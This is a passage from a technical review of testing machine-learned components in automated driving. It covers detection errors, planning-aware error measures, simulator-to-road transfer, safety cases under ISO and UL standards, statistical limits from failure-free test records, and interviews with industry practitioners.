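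Removing at most two points changed 245 of Apollo's detections. Apollo adds up a confidence score over the points in a region and discards the region if the total is too low, so losing a single point can make it miss an obstacle. PointRCNN's 17 changes are weaker evidence of an effect, because the number of obstacles it detected varied by four to seven between runs on identical data.

The next stage, trajectory prediction, forecasts where each detected object will move in the next few seconds. Pham and colleagues added the position errors they had measured for Apollo's detector to the input of two predictors.

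For Trajectron++, a widely used research model, typical errors did little harm. When every frame had the same error, the predicted path shifted by about the size of that error. But replacing an object's position in a single frame with its position in the previous frame shifted the predicted path by 1 to 2 m on average. This is probably because a predictor infers speed from changes in position. At ten frames a second, an error of 0.1 m in one frame looks like a change in speed of 1 m/s, whereas the same error in every frame doesn't affect the inferred speed.

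With Apollo's own predictor, by contrast, errors in every frame generally harmed predictions more than errors in every third frame, and they often moved the predicted path by several metres along the road. The test used only one scenario with one other car, so the sizes of these effects may not be typical. Still, engineers evidently can't judge how harmful a detection error is without knowing which predictor will receive it. The study's results also don't extend to crashes, because a brief wrong prediction may not change what the car does.

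### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

A planning-aware measure scores a detector's mistakes by how much they change what the car intends to do. The tester runs the planner, the component that chooses the car's path and speed, once with the true list of objects $O$ and once with the detector's list $\hat{O}$. If $u$ is the deceleration that the planner chooses, the error in that frame is

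$$|u(\hat{O}) - u(O)|.$$

If the detector misses a pedestrian in the car's lane, the planner chooses a braking rate of 0 instead of 7 m/s², so the error is 7. If it misses someone on the far pavement, the plan stays the same and the error is 0. A false detection in the lane also gives an error of 7, because the car brakes when no one is there.

The measure still needs the true list of objects, and faults in the planner affect its scores. If the planner ignores pedestrians, every missed pedestrian scores zero. Engineers also have to recalculate the scores whenever they change the planner, even if the detector stays the same.

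Scoring each frame separately also ignores how many frames in a row are missed. One missed frame scores 7 but delays braking by only a tenth of a second, so the car stops 1.4 m farther on. A measure that distinguishes five consecutive missed frames from twelve has to track the car's speed and position over time. The more accurately it reflects the consequences, the closer it comes to simulating the whole drive.

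### From the simulator to the road

Closed-loop tests mostly take place in simulators, so their verdicts also have to hold for a real car. *Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) compared a 1:16-scale car with a detailed simulation of it, using three steering networks. The steering angles were statistically indistinguishable in simulation and on the physical car, but the paths the cars followed differed statistically. A component-level result can therefore transfer to the real world even when the vehicle's behaviour does not.

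The simulator also underestimated some failures and overestimated others. In 642 tests with altered images, damage such as blur caused more frequent and more severe failures on the physical car than in the simulator, while images designed to deceive the network caused more failures in the simulator. Stocco and colleagues later put the transferability between the two environments at 60%.

The physical car had no sensor for its position on the track, so Stocco and colleagues estimated its position from camera images with another neural network, which they had trained on simulator images altered to look real. Part of the measured gap could therefore come from this network, although they checked its accuracy against human measurements.

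Simulators also differ from one another. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator. In one type of scenario, the car must make an emergency stop for a pedestrian crossing the road. The detailed simulator for this test produces laser data for the car to interpret, while the simple one supplies the true position of every object, so perception cannot fail there.

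The simple and detailed simulators gave the same verdict in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for the other, but most of this agreement was on scenarios that passed. The simple simulators found only 11.3% and 25.4% of the failures that the detailed ones found. The published rates imply that passing every scenario without running it would have matched the detailed simulators more often, in about 85% to 93% of cases.

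*SimFusion* tries to use the simple simulator only where its result is likely to be right. A classifier trained on the paired runs predicts whether the simulators will agree on a new scenario. If its confidence is above 0.8, the scenario runs in the simple simulator, and otherwise in the detailed one. In three hours of searching for pedestrian-braking failures, this method found an average of 247, compared with 76 when every test ran in the detailed simulator.

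The classifier did only 17% to 22% better than choosing the simulator at random, so most of the gain seems to come from mixing the two simulators. When Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of the braking scenarios that had been run only in the simple simulator and had passed, and reran them in the detailed one, 20% failed. Even the detailed simulator only approximates real driving. *SimFusion* is therefore useful for finding failures but not for showing that a scenario is safe.

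### Costs, and the search for a cause

| Test | What a failure supports | What a pass leaves open | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on recorded frames | The detector is wrong about these frames | Whether the car would react in time | 0.02 to 0.5 seconds per frame for the detectors that Pham and colleagues tested, plus labels |
| Vehicle in a simple simulator | Planning or control fails even with true positions, if the simple physics is accurate enough | Any failure of perception | About 15 to 80 seconds per scenario in *SimFusion* |
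| Vehicle in a detailed simulator | The whole system fails under simulated conditions | Whether real sensors and roads behave the same way | About 30 to 320 seconds in *SimFusion*, and up to 30 minutes for Ul Haq and colleagues |
| Physical vehicle | The system fails in these real conditions | Other roads, weather and traffic | Prohibitive over millions of kilometres, according to Crespo-Rodriguez and colleagues |

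Engineers who find a crash in a whole-vehicle test must still work out which component caused it, and the verdict "collision" helps little because different faults can lead to it. In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) used language models to write variants of known failures, and found that a variant can fail differently from the original. When they gave the models a description of how the original failure came about, the share of variants that clearly reproduced it rose by 6.7 percentage points, but the increase was not statistically significant. People still had to review the evidence for each variant.

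A more direct method is to build a component test from a recorded whole-vehicle run. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for Apollo's planner, which always produces the same plan from the same input. Rerunning a simulation rarely gives the planner exactly the same input at the same moment, and in one scenario the car avoided the collision in 16 of 20 runs. *DeFT* therefore records the messages between components, reconstructs the planner's input at each step and replays it to the planner alone. These tests reproduced all 658 collision failures from the original runs and took 44% to 78% less time than rerunning the simulations. If the recorded positions were right and the planner still chose a path into another car, the fault is in planning.

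A tester who suspects a detector fault can rerun the crash with the simulator's true positions in place of the detector's output. In the earlier examples, this would prevent the crash caused by boxes that were too short, even though every box had passed its own test. The crash on the wet road would still happen, which suggests that the fault is in the controller.

Sometimes changing either component prevents the crash. The car whose detector missed the pedestrian for twelve frames would have stopped in time if the controller had received the pedestrian's true positions. It would also have stopped in time with the same detector if the controller had kept to 40 km/h, because at that speed it has about 1.9 seconds, or 19 frames, to spare. Engineers cannot tell from the rerun whether the detector is too unreliable or the car too fast for it. They have to decide that when they set the requirements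 for each component.

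## What a safety case can rest on

Before the braking car goes on sale, its developers have to explain in a safety case why their test results justify selling it. *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (UL Standards & Engagement, 2023) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

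For the braking car, the main claim could be that the system is acceptably safe on city streets in daylight at up to 50 km/h. The argument divides this into smaller claims that each need evidence: the detector reports pedestrians early enough, the controller then brakes hard enough, and the car rarely brakes unnecessarily.

A safety case that claims "the car passed 30,000 tests" must also claim that the oracle would have noticed a failure. It needs evidence about the test equipment too. Bloomfield and colleagues tested a self-driving golf cart indoors by placing a panel with a printed picture of a car in front of it. The detector often classified the whole panel as a bed, apparently because of the white space around the picture. Many of the problems they found came from the equipment rather than the learned component, and they concluded that even the expected results would not have been clearly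 trustworthy.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the car meets $n$ pedestrians in independent tests and never fails. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a record is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-pn}.$$

If a component has failure rate $p$, the probability that it passes $n$ independent tests without a failure is about $e^{-pn}$. This drops to 5% when $pn = -\ln 0.05 \approx 3$, so after $n$ tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about $3/n$. For 30,000 such tests, the limit is about 1 in 10,000.

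This assumes that the oracle notices every failure. If it notices only a share $s$, failures show up at a rate of $sp$, and the limit on the true rate becomes

$$p < \frac{3}{s\,n}.$$

With $s = 0.5$, the same 30,000 tests support a limit of only 1 in 5,000, and a limit of 1 in 10,000 requires 60,000 clean tests.

The share can be much lower than half. In the *SimFusion* experiments, the simple simulators found only 11.3% and 25.4% of the failures that the detailed ones found. At those shares, 30,000 runs without a failure in a simple simulator support upper limits on the failure rate of about 1 in 1,130 and 1 in 2,540.

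Testers must also estimate $s$, usually from a small number of known failures. If an oracle detects 10 of 20, the best estimate is 0.5, but the 95% lower limit is about 0.30. Using that lower value gives a limit of about 1 in 3,000. Because both estimates can be wrong, the combined confidence is guaranteed only to be at least 90%. The 20 failures must also resemble those that occur on the road. If the oracle never detects a missed wheelchair user, $s$ is zero for that kind of failure, and no number of clean tests can put a limit on how often it happens.

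False alarms also affect the calculation. An oracle that raises a false alarm in 3% of tests produces about 900 of them in 30,000 tests, so the record counts as clean only after engineers have dismissed all 900. If they also wrongly dismiss one in ten real failures, $s$ falls from 0.5 to 0.45 and the limit becomes 1 in 4,500.

On the road, the number of trials needed is the bigger problem. Bloomfield and colleagues put the fatality rate of human drivers at 2 to 3 per billion miles. Someone would notice a fatal crash, so $s$ is close to 1, but showing that a car is no worse than human drivers would take 1 to 1.5 billion miles without a death. Simulation makes trials much cheaper, but the oracle and the simulator may miss more of the failures.

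### What the standards require

A standard uses "shall" for requirements that a developer must meet to claim conformity. Following the standard is usually voluntary unless a law or contract requires it.

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a failed chip or a programming error. ISO 21448 covers weaknesses that can remain even when a system works as its developers built it, such as a detector missing a pedestrian in glare. It applies to emergency intervention systems such as the car's automatic brake. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2024), better known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends both standards to AI. According to its introduction, AI is too varied and changes too quickly for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptably low risk, so the document concentrates on principles for a safety argument that developers write for each project.

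*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) restates the testing requirements of PD ISO/PAS 8800. Every test case for an AI component must include pass/fail criteria. Developers must test the components that can run alone, then the integrated AI system, and then confirm that the system meets its safety requirements within the larger vehicle system. To choose test cases, they must use a suitable combination of methods from ISO 26262: analysing requirements, grouping equivalent inputs, testing boundary values and guessing likely errors. These methods help testers choose inputs but do not supply the correct outputs, so a developer who has no exact expected output must still set a pass/fail criterion and justify it.

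UL 4600 covers products that operate without human supervision, so it is not written for a braking system in a car with a driver. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 as insufficient for higher levels of automation and uses UL 4600 to help close the gap. UL 4600 (*Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products*, 2020) requires a safety case, but Underwriters Laboratories says it sets no pass/fail criteria or acceptable levels of risk. Its scope, as reproduced by GlobalSpec, includes the effects of inaccurate or biased test data and of imprecise simulation models, so a developer who relies on labels or a simulator has to consider how their errors affect the case.

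An independent assessor has to check the safety case, but Koopman's *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard* explains that the assessor may work for the developers' company. The assessor mainly audits whether the case is complete and traceable. The developers' own experts can examine its technical substance, so the people who chose an oracle may also judge it.

Two documents on software testing cover AI in any industry. ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering* (TR 29119-11, 2020) calls the oracle problem the main challenge in testing AI systems. It describes metamorphic testing and back-to-back testing, but only as guidelines. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (TS 42119-2, 2025) contains requirements as well as guidance and calls for choosing techniques according to risk. It makes only two outside documents binding, which cover test processes and test documentation.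 It says testers "can" use the separate standard on test design techniques.

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to individual areas of aviation. EASA's existing guidance on machine learning is a concept paper, and *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) lists another issue of it among the plans for 2024 to 2027.

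| Document | Status | Force |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 edition; ISO closed comments on a working draft of the next edition's vocabulary in March 2026 | Requirements |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 edition | Requirements |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published December 2024; ISO marked it for revision in February 2026 | Requirements and guidance |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, March 2023 | Requires a safety case but sets no pass mark |
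| TR 29119-11 | Published November 2020; ISO/IEC closed a periodic review in March 2026 | Guidelines |
| TS 42119-2 | First edition, November 2025 | Requirements and guidance |
| EASA concept paper | Issue 02, March 2024 | Guidance |
| EASA specifications | Open for consultation in November 2025 | Proposal |

### A worked argument for stop signs

Hawkins shows how a developer might meet the requirements of ISO/PAS 8800 for a learned detector of stop signs. Hawkins starts with how many missed signs are acceptable per 1,000 miles, then considers how many frames the car needs to confirm a sign and how far away it must start braking. Under the resulting requirements, the detector must find a sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which the sign is within 80 m, and must place the sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

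The developer then replaces these with a single requirement that can be checked on labelled images, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The developer starts with about 52,000 images from German roads and removes those with signs that do not apply in Britain. Trained staff label the images, and someone checks a random sample of their bounding boxes. People who did not develop the detector prepare the final test set, which includes images with artificial haze. The chosen model meets the requirement up to a haze level of 0.5.

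The oracle here consists of human labels plus the metamorphic assumption that adding haze to an image does not change its correct label. That assumption fails if the haze hides the sign completely, so someone also has to check the altered images.

Like other average miss rates, the 95% figure does not show which signs were missed. A detector that misses one sign in 20 completely and finds all the others in every frame would meet it.

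The weakest step is probably the one from the safety requirements to the average precision threshold of 0.90. To justify that threshold, Hawkins asks the developer to show that bounding boxes bad enough to fail it also break the 1.2 m position requirement. This would rule out false alarms about position, but a safety case needs the converse, that a detector which breaks the position requirement will also fail the threshold.

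### What companies accept as enough

*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao et al., 2026) reports interviews with nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries about how they test automated driving. The practitioners judge results by collisions, scenario coverage, success and fault rates, accuracy, human interventions and comfort. Most of these criteria are stated properties or averages of results scored against known answers, and none is a metamorphic relation or a comparison between versions.

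Interviewees and outside bodies both judge whether a system has been tested enough. One interviewee compares results with requirements written before the tests begin. Two rely partly on engineering experience when it is unclear how much testing is enough. Outside bodies run certification tests, but one interviewee considers these a minimum and the record of human drivers the higher standard. Time and money also affect how much testing takes place.

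Two interviewees decide when to release a system by checking whether it keeps behaving as expected as the mileage grows. One described releases in stages, each with its own mileage target. The $3/n$ rule can translate such a target into a bound on the failure rate, but only for failures that somebody would notice. Even the interviewee who uses goal structuring notation, a type of diagram that links claims to their evidence, said that "safe enough" remains hard to define. The interviewees knew of no generally effective way to set that limit or to argue that learned systems are safe.

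Seven of the nine participants came through the researchers' own contacts, and the study relies on what they said rather than on company records. But a second study points to the same difficulty. In *From Research to Practice* (Song, Nouri and colleagues, 2026), practitioners at a large carmaker proposed 12 questions about testing, and five people rated them. Two questions tied for the highest rating, 4.4 out of 5: how to argue that testing is complete for a system in which learning covers the whole path from sensors to driving, and how the system's architecture should change the way they test it.

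The researchers found 17 relevant papers among 1,389. Sixteen are about generating difficult scenarios, and one addresses completeness. When 21 practitioners discussed the papers, they thought CoCoMagic, the tool that compares how far two versions break a relation, could help them test updates. They also valued a method that calculates the hardest situations a car can still handle. But they had no agreed way to set a coverage target or to relate coverage to safety. Generating more scenarios does not solve either problem, and it makes a reliable oracle more important because nobody can review so many runs by hand.

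### The four approaches compared

The costs in the table come from the experiments in earlier sections, so they show only rough orders of magnitude.

| Approach | What someone must supply | Cost per test | Typical false alarms | Typical missed faults | Claim it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain the answer another way | Labels, a simulator's record or a checked judge | About 82 seconds to label a pedestrian; 7 seconds and $0.03 for a model's verdict | The label or judge is wrong | Objects that the labels also omit; rare cases | The error rate on images like these is below a stated figure |
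| Compare related runs | A relation, a way to alter inputs and a tolerance | One extra run, plus time to read reports | The alteration changes the right answer; the tolerance is too tight | Errors that affect both runs alike | The output stays consistent under these changes |
| Compare independent versions | A second version with different weaknesses | One extra run, plus about 38 seconds to review a disputed box | The other version is wrong; both actions are acceptable | Errors that both versions make | The new release is no worse than the old one in situations like these |
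| Check stated properties | Conditions, thresholds and trustworthy measurements | About 30 to 320 seconds in a detailed simulator | The threshold is too strict; no car could have avoided the crash | Anything missing from the list | The car met these conditions in situations like these |

As Chandrasekaran and colleagues note, passing every metamorphic relation does not show that a system is free of faults. In a safety case, passing them is therefore best used to support a claim about robustness, with a separate measurement of how often the output for the original input is correct.

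### Assigning them to the braking car

For the pedestrian detector, a labelled sample of real encounters gives the basic miss rate. The sample should cover whole encounters, because the number of consecutive missed frames determines whether the car stops in time. A laser scanner can then help find pedestrians that both the detector and the labellers missed. Metamorphic relations can test the effects of rain, darkness and clothing. The carmaker's practitioners had seen a system miss part or all of a person because of the colour of their clothes, so a useful relation is that the detector should still detect a pedestrian when only the colour of their coat changes.

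The detector also has to run on the car's own chip, and one interviewee reported that models can behave differently after conversion for the vehicle. Comparing the original and converted networks on the same frames is a good test for this, because the two should agree almost exactly. The comparison won't reveal errors that both networks make, so the detector's own tests have to cover those.

Checking the controller against stated properties works better than comparing it with a reference controller, because many ways of braking are acceptable. A simple simulator can supply the true positions, and the tester checks whether the controller kept the 2 m gap, whether it stayed within a limit on needless braking, and whether any crash was avoidable. If the controller was trained by reinforcement learning, the tester can check the training program separately by running it on problems with known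 answers.

The complete car needs two sets of tests. The first contains the hardest situations the car can still handle, such as a pedestrian who appears 17 m ahead and leaves it 0.23 seconds, or about two frames, to start braking. These tests are good at finding faults, but they don't support the $3/n$ limit because such situations are rarer on the road than in the test set. The second set is a random sample of ordinary encounters. In a detailed simulator, 30,000 of them would take about 250 to 2,700 hours on one computer. Tests on a track and on public roads then have to show how far the simulated results apply to the real car.

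After an update, the clean record still applies only to the old version, but comparing the two versions can extend some of that evidence to the new one. Suppose the old version's failure rate is below 1 in 5,000, and the new version does no worse in any of 30,000 random encounters. New failures then occur in fewer than about 1 in 10,000 encounters, so the new version's total failure rate is below 3 in 10,000, with a combined confidence of at least 90%. Failures that both versions share don't weaken this argument, because the old limit already includes them. However, the argument assumes that the tester recognises every harmful difference between the versions. If the comparison reveals only half of them, the limit on new failures doubles and the limit on the total rises to 4 in 10,000.
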